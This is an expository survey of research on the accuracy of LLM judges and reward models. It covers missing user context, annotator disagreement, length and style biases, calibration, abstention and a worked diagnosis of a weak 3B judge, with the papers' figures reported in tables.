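| Model | Criteria: without | Criteria: with | Scenarios: with | Multifaceted: without | Multifaceted: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, scalar | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
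| The same model, trained to use context | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 51.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% | 49.6% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 50.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 50.1% | 64.0% |

Without context, every model's accuracy was near chance. The small prompted judge reached 85.0% when given a one-sentence criterion, so a lack of information explained much of its apparent weakness. It was less accurate when given a scenario, which required it to infer what the user wanted from their situation.

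After training on about 34,000 examples, the small scalar model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo. The criteria and scenario tests came from the same source as most of this training data, but Multifaceted Bench did not. The model still gained 10.8 points on Multifaceted Bench, nearly as much as the 11.8 it gained on the criteria test.

Even so, it was wrong on more than a fifth of the Multifaceted pairs. Pitis and colleagues point out that the benchmark's creators did not design its pairs to reverse, so some may remain ambiguous even with the system prompt. Supplying context therefore raises the highest accuracy a judge can reach, but not necessarily to 100%.

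Small judges can also disregard a stated criterion. In another test, the researchers told the models that they wanted examples of bad responses and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A judge that followed this instruction would reverse its usual choices. On Preference Bench, Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the original labels 88.3% of the time without the instruction and 86.5% with it, so it almost completely ignored the instruction. With the instruction, the 70B model's agreement fell to 30.8% and the small trained model's fell to 29.3%.

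The small Llama model may therefore be better at choosing between two good responses on a stated criterion than at choosing a response it would normally rate as bad. That would be a problem for users with unusual tastes, even if they explained them clearly.

### Guessing the missing context

When nobody supplies the context, a judge has to infer it before comparing the responses. Pitis and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in reward between two responses. Let D be the judge's estimate when it knows the true context, and G its estimate when it has guessed the context. Then:

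|Δ − G| ≤ |Δ − D| + |D − G|

Suppose response A is better than response B by 2 points for this user. With the right context, the judge would score A higher by 1.5 points, but it guesses the context wrong and scores B higher by 1 point. Its total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from judging and 2.5 from guessing the context wrong.

A more detailed context makes judging easier but is harder to guess. At the extreme, a context such as "this user prefers A" leaves nothing to judge, but guessing it is as hard as the original problem.

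A context guessed only from the prompt and the responses adds no information about the user, so it can't raise the maximum accuracy a judge can reach. It can still help a judge get closer to that maximum. When GPT-4 wrote likely contexts for response pairs from Chatbot Arena, Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 76.7%. The model trained to use context gained less than one percentage point.

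A user's past choices help the model predict what that user will prefer. The researchers created five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the criteria test as each of these users would. The trained model scored 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from two of the user's choices, and 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices. With the user's actual profile, it scored 80.3%. These invented users probably had much more consistent tastes than the people in PersonalRewardBench, so real users' histories may be less informative.

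### Rubrics from real users

*Personalized RewardBench* pairs a response that meets a real user's requirements with one that avoids them. Each question has a rubric of about five requirements. Human raters gave the preferred responses 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the rubric, and the others 1.4 to 1.5.

Without the rubric or the user's history, a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 65% to 69%, depending on the subject, and the best result by any model on any subject was 75.9%. Gemini 3 Flash was almost always right once it had the rubric, so the paper attributes the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that a judge can't infer from the text.

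The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. In Pitis and colleagues' pairs, the preferred response switches with the context, so a judge that doesn't see the context can get at most 50% right. Here each pair has only one label, so the highest accuracy possible without the rubric is unknown, and part of the gap may come from the models' own errors.

Judges can also beat chance without knowing the user, because the rejected responses were slightly worse in general and some rubric points cover what most people would want. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, and the rejected response gave narrowly technical advice instead. Adding a second user with the opposite requirements for each pair would show how much of the score comes from general quality.

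Superficial wording seems to matter little. When another model paraphrased all the responses, the accuracy of six scalar models changed by at most 2.1 points.

The reward models were less accurate when given raw user histories, but their accuracy recovered when a separate planner first turned each history into a predicted rubric. This follows Pitis and colleagues' two steps, in which one model infers the context and another judges.

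Training reward models on descriptions of users had mixed results. With Llama 3.1 8B, the descriptions helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary scalar model's accuracy on lifestyle questions fell from 71.2% to 68.6%.

### How often people disagree, and why

Researchers often treat disagreement between annotators as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs with only slight preferences. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

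They then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, which could overlap.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

One underspecified prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. Most prompts also don't say how long the answer should be, so people can disagree about which response is better even when the task is clear.

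A judge that recognised such disputes could call a tie or report low confidence. Zhang and colleagues let a prompted judge call a tie, but on MultiPref it named a winner on 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. The judge named a winner less often when most annotators had called a tie, so it had some ability to recognise similar responses but little to recognise disagreement among annotators.

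Picking the majority's favourite on a disputed pair is fine if only accuracy matters. But it hides the disagreement from the developer, and a policy trained on the verdict will learn as much from a disputed pair as from a clear one.

To detect disputes, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. The standard deviation represents how much people disagree about the response. The researchers counted a difference of more than 1.5 between the two responses' rewards as a strong preference and a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie.

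Suppose A's mean reward is 0.2 higher than B's and the rewards are independent. If both standard deviations are 1, about 18% of people strongly prefer A and 11% strongly prefer B. If both are 0.3, almost no one has a strong preference and 71% of people call a tie. An ordinary scalar model would give the same difference of 0.2 in both cases.

On MultiPref, the new model was about as accurate as the ordinary one (66.4% and 66.3%). Given a pair that strongly divided opinion and one that did not, it scored the divided pair higher for disagreement 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model and 50% by chance. This is an improvement, but the score is still too unreliable for deciding which individual pairs to trust.

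Judges can also penalise a chatbot for sensibly asking what an ambiguous prompt means. On underspecified prompts, responses that asked the user for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48. A policy trained with such a judge would probably learn not to ask for clarification.

### Supplying the answers to follow-up questions

Underspecified prompts are common in benchmarks. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 prompts from five datasets. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some prompts in more than one category. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the prompts as needing more context.

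For each of these, the researchers generated follow-up questions with plausible answers. A request for a five-day trip around Switzerland might lead to questions about the budget, preferred activities and travelling companions. They picked one answer to each question and gave the question-answer pairs to the judges. In some tests, they also gave the pairs to the chatbots writing the responses.

The added context could change which chatbot won. The table compares GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties making up the rest.

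| Who had the context | Language-model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini | People: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39% / 53% | 40% / 49% |
| Judges only | 54% / 46% | 41% / 51% |
| Judges and chatbots | 68% / 32% | 53% / 33% |

Human judges reversed their verdict only when the chatbots also had the context, so the reversal may mean that GPT-4o is better at adapting its answers, not that the original verdicts were wrong. Giving language-model judges the context was enough to reverse their verdict, even though the responses stayed the same.

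The judges also agreed with one another more when they had context. Malaviya and colleagues measure agreement as the average share of judges who side with the majority. Five judges choosing at random between two responses would score 69%. The language models scored 64% to 73% without context and 75% to 81% when only the judges had it. Three people choosing at random would score 75%, or a bit less if they sometimes called ties. Human agreement rose from 66–71% to 71–75%, so it may have been little better than chance even with context.

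Higher agreement suggests that a judge that could ask questions would give less arbitrary verdicts. It doesn't mean the judges were right about what the original users wanted, because the answers were invented. Each answer would apply to every response to the same prompt, so a developer training a policy on 100,000 prompts with eight responses each would need 100,000 sets of answers, not 800,000.

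Written criteria can be ambiguous too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses OpenAI's proposed rubric for detecting political bias. The rubric relies on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions understand differently, so a judge given the rubric must still choose an interpretation.

### Reporting the split

Instead of naming a winner, a judge can estimate what share of people would prefer each response. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, to write this share as a number. Their best method was reinforcement learning with this reward:

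reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to B being better, and y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. Suppose 65% of people prefer B. A judge that outputs 1 receives an average reward of 0.65, one that outputs 0.5 receives 0.75, and one that outputs 0.65 receives 0.7725, the highest possible. The judge therefore gets the highest average reward by reporting the share of people who prefer B, even though each training pair needs only one person's choice. The usual reward, 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, is highest on average when the judge always picks the response most people prefer.

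The table compares this training with two ways of using the untrained models' probabilities for "A" and "B". Rescaling divides the log-odds by a constant chosen using separate labelled pairs. With a constant of 2, for example, a probability of 90% becomes 75%. The squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's share and the actual share.

| Model and method | Squared error | Agreement with majority | Order consistency |
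|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 0.116 | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Gemma, rescaled | 0.084 | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Gemma, trained | 0.076 | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.178 | 73.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, rescaled | 0.117 | 74.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, trained | 0.089 | 85.8% | 90.1% |

Rescaling achieved 80% of the reduction in squared error for Gemma and 68% for Qwen, so much of the original problem was overconfidence. Rescaling can't correct a verdict on the wrong side of 50%, and training helped most with those verdicts.

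Li and colleagues simulated the "people" in this experiment by having Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the responses while playing randomly selected personas. They also tested the judges on PandaLM, an out-of-distribution set with three human votes per pair. The trained Gemma and Qwen models agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That comparison left out the untrained Gemma and Qwen models. It also measured only whether each verdict matched the majority, so it doesn't show that the judges' stated shares match those of real people.

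*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges directly on the distribution of human ratings, which avoids simulated voters but requires several ratings per item. A judge's probabilities can also be useful without training. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o's accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 80.5% to 83.2% when its possible scores were averaged, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score.

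Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement among annotators with several scalar models. They train the first on the shares of annotators who preferred each response, then train each later model on the errors that remain. Their prediction for response A is the weighted share of models that score it above response B. Two to four models matched human votes better than any single model that can predict only 0% or 100%. When annotators split 65/35, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.35², or about 0.12. A single judge that can output 65% doesn't have this limit, so the result isn't evidence against using one generative judge.

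Even an accurate vote share can be misleading. Suppose 40% of people find only response A acceptable, while the other 60% would be happy with either A or B and choose at random. A will get 70% of the votes and B 30%, although A would satisfy everybody.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues recommend accounting for every rating a person considers reasonable (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, 2025). In a test of five commercial models judging whether text was toxic, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one theirs selected.

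### Declining to judge

A judge can also give no verdict when it is unsure. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses this rule, where f measures how strongly the judge prefers A:

- If f is above a threshold λ, choose A.
- If f is below −λ, choose B.
- Otherwise, abstain.

The developer sets λ using labelled pairs. *SCOPE* (2026) sets it to keep the expected error rate among accepted verdicts within a chosen limit. On the test with 90/10 and 55/45 pairs, a limit of 10% would force even a perfect judge to abstain on every 55/45 pair. It would judge only half of the pairs and be right on 90% of those.

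Both guarantees require the new pairs to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means they come from the same source. A developer therefore can't rely on an old threshold after the users, prompts or chatbots change, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Abstaining also doesn't show why the judge was unsure. A small model may have low confidence on a maths problem with one right answer, and high confidence on a question of taste that divides people. The maths problem needs a better judge, while the question of taste needs information about the user. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether judges can recognise when they lack a sufficient basis for a verdict.

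Using several judges may help identify unreliable verdicts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates how far to trust each decision by a panel of judges, instead of measuring only the panel's average quality. But if every judge assumes the same kind of user, they may agree on a verdict that is wrong for the person who asked.

### Should a judge predict the majority?

If a developer has to choose one response and knows nothing about the user, choosing the majority's favourite disappoints the fewest people. It also filters out some mistakes, because one annotator may miss an error that two others notice. Results on PersonalRewardBench suggest that small models still have a lot to learn about what most people like.

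The case against favoring the majority's preference is strongest in policy training. If 65% of people prefer concise answers, a policy rewarded for pleasing the majority may learn to write concisely every time. Nearly every answer would then disappoint the 35% who want more detail. Halpern and colleagues warn that this kind of training can amplify majority views and make responses less diverse.

A majority vote also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer a response. Suppose 55% of users gain one point of satisfaction from getting A instead of B, while 45% gain five points from getting B instead of A. A wins the vote, but choosing B adds an average of 2.25 points per user, compared with 0.55 for A. Pitis and colleagues note a related problem with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which combines hidden contexts by the Borda rule. This rule ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives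 and can underserve some groups.

What most annotators prefer may also differ from what most users prefer. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different people, and it gave higher ratings for people from Western cultures and people with higher incomes. Human ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with Gemini's, so this evidence is tentative.

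Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate policy for each of their reward models. A chatbot could then show several answers, let the user choose a policy, or sample policies in proportion to their weights. They accept that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested subjects. Their method can't ensure that the policies reflect people's favourites among three or more responses, because pairwise votes don't contain enough information.

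A developer can record disagreement and still get majority verdicts. If a judge predicts a 65% share for A, then A is also the predicted winner, and Li and colleagues' training improved predictions of both the winner and the share. But the share is useful only if it describes the people the chatbot will serve, and checking that requires several votes per pair from those people.

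## Why does accuracy fall, and how can the causes be told apart?

Missing information about the user limits any judge's accuracy, but a judge can have everything it needs and still choose badly. It may rely on length or formatting, have lost useful knowledge during training, or be unable to check what the responses claim. Its verdicts may also change from one run to the next. These faults can all produce the same accuracy score, but each needs a different remedy.

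Correlations are a poor guide to which fault is responsible. If a judge picks the longer response on 70% of pairs, it may favour length, or the longer responses may be better. To find out, a researcher has to change a response's length while keeping its content the same, then check whether the verdict changes.

### Length and formatting

People often prefer detailed, well-organised answers, so length and formatting predict many of the labels in preference data. A reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding these features directly, but it can then overrate long, tidy answers that are wrong.

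In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects reward models' judgments. They collected a right and a wrong answer to each question and had GPT-4o produce three versions of each: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine pairs per question. The right answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" pairs, the wrong answer does in "hard" pairs, and the styles match in "normal" pairs. A reward model that relied only on content would score highly on all three types, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains.

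| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average of nearly 40 models, yet it did worse than guessing on hard pairs, where style favoured the wrong answer. Its log-odds of being right were 2.09 on easy pairs and −0.14 on hard ones. If style adds or subtracts a fixed amount, correctness contributes the midpoint, 0.98, and style contributes half the gap, 1.11, so by this rough measure style mattered slightly more than correctness. The midpoint corresponds to 73% accuracy, close to the model's 74.7% on normal pairs.

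SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the right answer was the plainer one. A model can therefore score well on hard pairs without ignoring style, because a preference for plainer answers also raises its score.

Style also had more influence where errors were difficult to spot. The Skywork model scored 28.4% on hard maths pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising, which cut chat answers from about 350 tokens to 40. Some summaries may have lost useful content, so the effect of style may be smaller than these scores suggest.

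Newer reward models can have the reverse problem, a bias against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five scalar models wrong and right answers of similar length to grade-school maths problems, then replaced the right answers with wordier versions, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older model then chose the right answer more often, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often. This may partly explain why the newer Skywork models did so badly in Luo and colleagues' competition.

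Fein and colleagues then removed the bias from inside the models. They averaged each model's internal state over wordy right answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction for length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the internal state for a new response, the corrected state is:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected state would be (0, 4). The correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. The same method also reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

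Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) made a similar edit to a reward model's final layer in *BiasReducer*, choosing which cues to remove for each new dataset without looking at its labels. The edit raised the average accuracy of five scalar models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. The smallest Llama-based model, GRM-3B, rose from 48.9% to 54.1%. Because the edit left the rest of each model unchanged, the models already had the information needed for the extra correct choices, but had given more weight to style.

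These tests use pairs on which style is misleading, so reducing its influence was likely to help. Reducing it can hurt accuracy on ordinary pairs, because people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer response.

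### A read-out that favours short answers

A length bias can also come from how a developer extracts the verdict from the model. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open instruction-tuned models on ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. Most scored between 54% and 62%. Llama 3.2 3B scored 58.0% overall, but on question answering it was right on 90% of pairs where the better answer was the more concise one and 30% of pairs where it was the more complete one.

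The researchers scored each response by adding up the log-probabilities these models assigned to its tokens, rather than prompting the models for a verdict, so every extra token lowered the score. Suppose a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.5 per token and a 10-token answer has 0.3. The totals are −13.9 and −12.0, so the shorter answer scores higher even though each of its tokens is less likely. Dividing by length gives −0.69 and −1.20, and the longer answer scores higher. The near-chance results are therefore weak evidence about how well the same models would judge if prompted for a verdict.

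Franzone and colleagues divided by length for their own legal benchmark, whose pairs test whether a response sticks to the supplied passages and declines to answer when they are insufficient. Refusals took about 11 tokens and attempted answers about 100, and the passages determined which was better. The researchers trained two small models with DPO, first on the original legal pairs and then on a version with refusals and bad answers rewritten to similar lengths.

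| Training data | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs and general pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

Only the wording of the legal pairs changed between the second and third rows, so the result looks like strong evidence that length had been lowering accuracy. But the researchers had also length-balanced the test pairs, so the models may have partly learned to recognise the rewritten refusals.

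Results on other legal questions avoid that problem, and they show smaller gains. Training raised Ministral's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about US housing law, and from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar exam questions, though there were only 117 of these, so the second gain could be due to chance. The housing results also showed a bias unrelated to length. Before training, Ministral almost always scored "Yes" above "No", so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of those whose answer was no. Training changed these figures to 60.7% and 74.2%. The bias wasn't visible in the original overall score of 54.2%, so it helps to check a judge's accuracy separately for each possible answer.

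### What training can erase

Fine-tuning on one preference dataset can strengthen the features that separate good from bad responses in that dataset and weaken others that would be useful on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with representation anchoring, a method described in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*.

They studied a setting in which a small scalar model learns from correct labels and then labels the training data for a larger one. In one pairing, Llama 3.2 1B taught Llama 3.1 8B. During training, they compared the larger model's internal state with that of a frozen copy from before training and added a penalty for the difference:

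loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two states

The average covers the tokens of both responses. Of the three values tried for λ, 0.0001 worked best. At that value, shifting every number in the internal state by 10 would add 0.01 to the loss for each response. A stronger penalty made the model worse because it also stopped the model from learning the preferences.

The table shows how many points the larger Llama model gained over its small teacher after training on HelpSteer3. It includes simpler ways of limiting how much a model changes.

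| Method | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic Helpful (unfamiliar) | UltraFeedback (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Stopping early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Training fewer parameters | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Keeping parameters near their old values | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring the internal state | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every method that limited how much training changed the model improved its results on unfamiliar data, which supports the idea that ordinary training damages something useful. But this case favoured anchoring. Across all 24 combinations of model family, training set and unfamiliar test set, the larger models beat their teachers by an average of 2.4 points with ordinary training and 3.4 with anchoring. One anchored Qwen model did worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

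Anchoring also left most of the problem unsolved. On unfamiliar datasets, the anchored models scored 5.45 points below the strong models that Le and colleagues used as a ceiling, and only 0.23 points of that gap came from the teachers' imperfect labels. The datasets differ in prompts, writing style and annotators' standards, and the researchers say their experiments don't show that drift in the internal state is the only cause.

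A simple test for a trained generative judge is to give the model it was trained from the same prompt and unfamiliar pairs. If that earlier model does better, training has made the judge less accurate on those pairs, as happened outside reasoning tasks with the judge Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract.

The untrained version of a scalar model has no layer for scoring responses, so the two can't be compared directly. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained simple classifiers on the internal states of frozen models to see what information those states contained. For UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the classifier identified helpful responses with 74.5% accuracy and harmless ones with 54.5%. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the figures were 61.3% and 78.1%.

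UltraRM may have gained information about helpfulness and lost information about harm. This evidence is only correlational, though. Llama 2 Chat is not UltraRM's exact starting point, and a classifier can find information that the reward model never uses. Some scores are also uninformative, such as the 90.9% that five of the models got on complexity, probably because the classifier gave the same answer every time.

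### Checking several requirements

A judge that has the right information and no bias towards style may still be unable to tell whether a response does what the user asked. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 141 instructions containing 653 separate requirements. The judge marks each requirement as met, partly met or not met. For example, one instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree."

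Llama 3.2 3B Instruct marked 77.0% of the requirements correctly. That sounds respectable until you notice that people had marked 555 of the 653 as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would score 85.0%. The researchers therefore also report macro-F1. For each label, let P be the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and R the share of true cases it finds. Then:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

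Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.92 on that label and 0 on the other two, for a macro-F1 of 0.31. Llama scored 0.441, so it detected some failures but missed many. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.529, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637. Partly met requirements were hardest for every model examined closely, and the models often marked them as met.

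This benchmark gives judges the complete list of requirements, so missing context probably doesn't explain the low scores. But the two small models had to answer without reasoning, and might have done better with it. Reasoning improved macro-F1 for every larger model that the researchers tested both with and without it.

A developer could test whether the error comes from checking by doing that step for the judge. In the example, the prompt would state that "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an "e". If the judge then marks the requirement as not met, its earlier error came from failing to find the letters. If it still marks the requirement as met, it can't apply the rule even when given the facts.

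A judge may also form one overall opinion and repeat it for every criterion. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on answers to questions about images. People compared each pair of answers on up to five criteria, such as accuracy and creativity, and for most pairs, different criteria favoured different answers. The researchers mostly kept pairs of answers that were similar in length, which limits its effect.

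Xiong and colleagues gave the judges one criterion at a time. When two criteria favoured opposite answers, they counted how often a judge got both right. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a judge that preferred the same answer under both criteria would never succeed. The table compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with three judges that other teams trained from it, and with OpenAI's o4-mini.

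| Judge | Open-ended: single criteria | Open-ended: both conflicting criteria | Reasoning: single criteria | Reasoning: both conflicting criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained as a judge | 54.4% | 17.3% | 55.3% | 25.6% |
| R1-Reward | 55.8% | 20.4% | 54.5% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7% | 18.0% | 53.2% | 16.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2% | 8.4% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 43.1% | 80.9% | 65.8% |

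UnifiedReward did slightly better than the untrained model on single criteria but much worse on conflicting ones. It gave different verdicts for opposed criteria on only 16.5% of the open-ended pairs that contained a conflict. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to training on a single overall preference per pair, which is plausible because such labels never reward a judge for changing its verdict when the criterion changes. But the three trained judges differ in more than their labels, and the comparison didn't include the same model trained on separate labels for each criterion. The judges also had to interpret images, so text-only judges might do better.

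### Familiar writing

A judge might favour text that resembles its own. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated the responses in MCJudgeBench, and Lee, Koh and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Qwen3.5-4B, which judged 85.3% of the requirements correctly. They cite 2024 research in which judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them. Such a preference could explain why Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than Llama, but it could also simply be a better model.

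Fein and colleagues found that scalar models systematically reward or penalise responses that resemble the writing of particular language models. Removing a single direction, which worked for length, was not enough to correct this. They also cite Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

None of this shows how often a small generative judge picks the wrong response because the writing is familiar. A cleaner test would have an unrelated model paraphrase both responses, then check whether the judge still prefers the response from its own model family. *Personalized RewardBench* found that paraphrasing barely changed the accuracy of six scalar models. But the same model had written both responses in every pair, so neither should have been much more familiar than the other.

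### Unstable verdicts

When Lee, Koh and colleagues sampled each of Llama 3.2 3B's judgements five times, 35.4% of its labels changed at least once. The share was 24.2% for Qwen3.5-4B and 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. A developer can avoid this variation by always taking the most likely output, but that doesn't make the judge more accurate.

Llama's labels also depended on the layout of the judging prompt. With random sampling turned off, rearranging or reformatting the prompt changed 10.5% of the labels, or 27.6% if unreadable outputs count as changes. Lightly paraphrasing or reorganising the response changed only 4.5%.

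These are interventions, so they show that irrelevant changes alter the verdict, but not whether this instability lowers accuracy. If a judge has almost no basis for preferring either response, small changes will flip its verdict, and making it consistent won't make it more accurate. Averaging several runs will help if the judge already favours the right answer more often than not.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, tried to remove instability through training. Their judge writes eight arguments about each pair of responses, each with a vote of −1 for response 1 or +1 for response 2. They add the average vote to the average of the labels the judge gave that pair earlier in training, and the sign of the total determines the new label. For example, if five votes go to response 1 and three to response 2, the average vote is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the total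 is +0.25, so the new label is response 2 and training rewards the three arguments that chose it. Arguments that agree with the label and closely resemble the others get a small bonus.

The table shows how Qwen3-4B did when it had to be right in both orders.

| Training | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| GRPO with human labels | 71.4% | 51.1% | 61.3% |
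| ConsistRM | 74.2% | 56.1% | 65.2% |

ConsistRM raised accuracy on the standard version of RewardBench by only 1.7 points, from 78.6% to 80.3%, compared with 4.5 points when the judge had to be right in both response orders. Much of the improvement therefore came from fewer verdicts that changed with the order. The method can also reinforce a consistent mistake, because it treats the judge's own majority verdict as correct. Liang and colleagues used human labels to remove pairs that the untrained model already got right in all eight attempts, although they describe the training as free of human labels.

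### Diagnosing a 3B judge at 52%

The numbers in this example are invented, but each step is feasible in practice. Suppose a developer prompts a 3-billion-parameter chat model to compare 5,000 pairs of responses, and it scores 52%. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the model is slightly better than guessing. It was never trained as a judge, so such training can't have caused the low accuracy.

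The easiest check is to count ties and unreadable verdicts. Suppose the judge was right on 2,600 pairs, wrong on 2,000 and gave no clear winner on 400. Its score is 52% if those 400 earn nothing and 56% if they earn half a point each, so the scoring rule accounts for four points. If there were no such verdicts, the developer could move on to other causes.

Next, the developer runs every pair in the opposite order and averages the judge's probabilities across both orders. If accuracy rises to 58%, position bias had been masking some correct preferences. If many verdicts flip but averaging doesn't help, the judge probably can barely distinguish the better response in those pairs, and the low accuracy has another cause.

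The third step is to split the pairs by length. Suppose the judge is right on 72% of pairs where the better response is longer and 44% where it is shorter, with equal numbers of each. The average is still 58%, so the difference doesn't show in the overall score. Another model then rewrites the responses to similar lengths without changing their content. If accuracy becomes about 60% on both groups, the judge had been relying on length. If the gap remains, the longer responses in the first group may have been more obviously better.

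The rewriting needs a control, because any paraphrase might make the responses easier to judge. The developer can have the same model paraphrase the responses at their original lengths and see whether accuracy changes. The developer can test other cues the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several that a program can count, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

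The developer then adds the missing context, such as what each user said they wanted, and gives both versions of the prompt to a larger model too. The developer makes both changes because either one alone can be misleading.

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| 3B judge | 60% | 74% |
| Larger judge | 63% | 84% |

The larger judge outscores the small one by ten points with context but only three without it, which suggests that the small judge also has trouble using the context. If the developer had tested the judges only without context, they might have concluded that size hardly matters. If context had helped neither judge, the supplied description might be irrelevant or the labels unreliable. If it had helped only the larger one, the small judge would need an easier prompt or more training.

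Another useful test is to give the judge a different user's context. If the judge was using information about the individual, its accuracy should fall back to about 60%.

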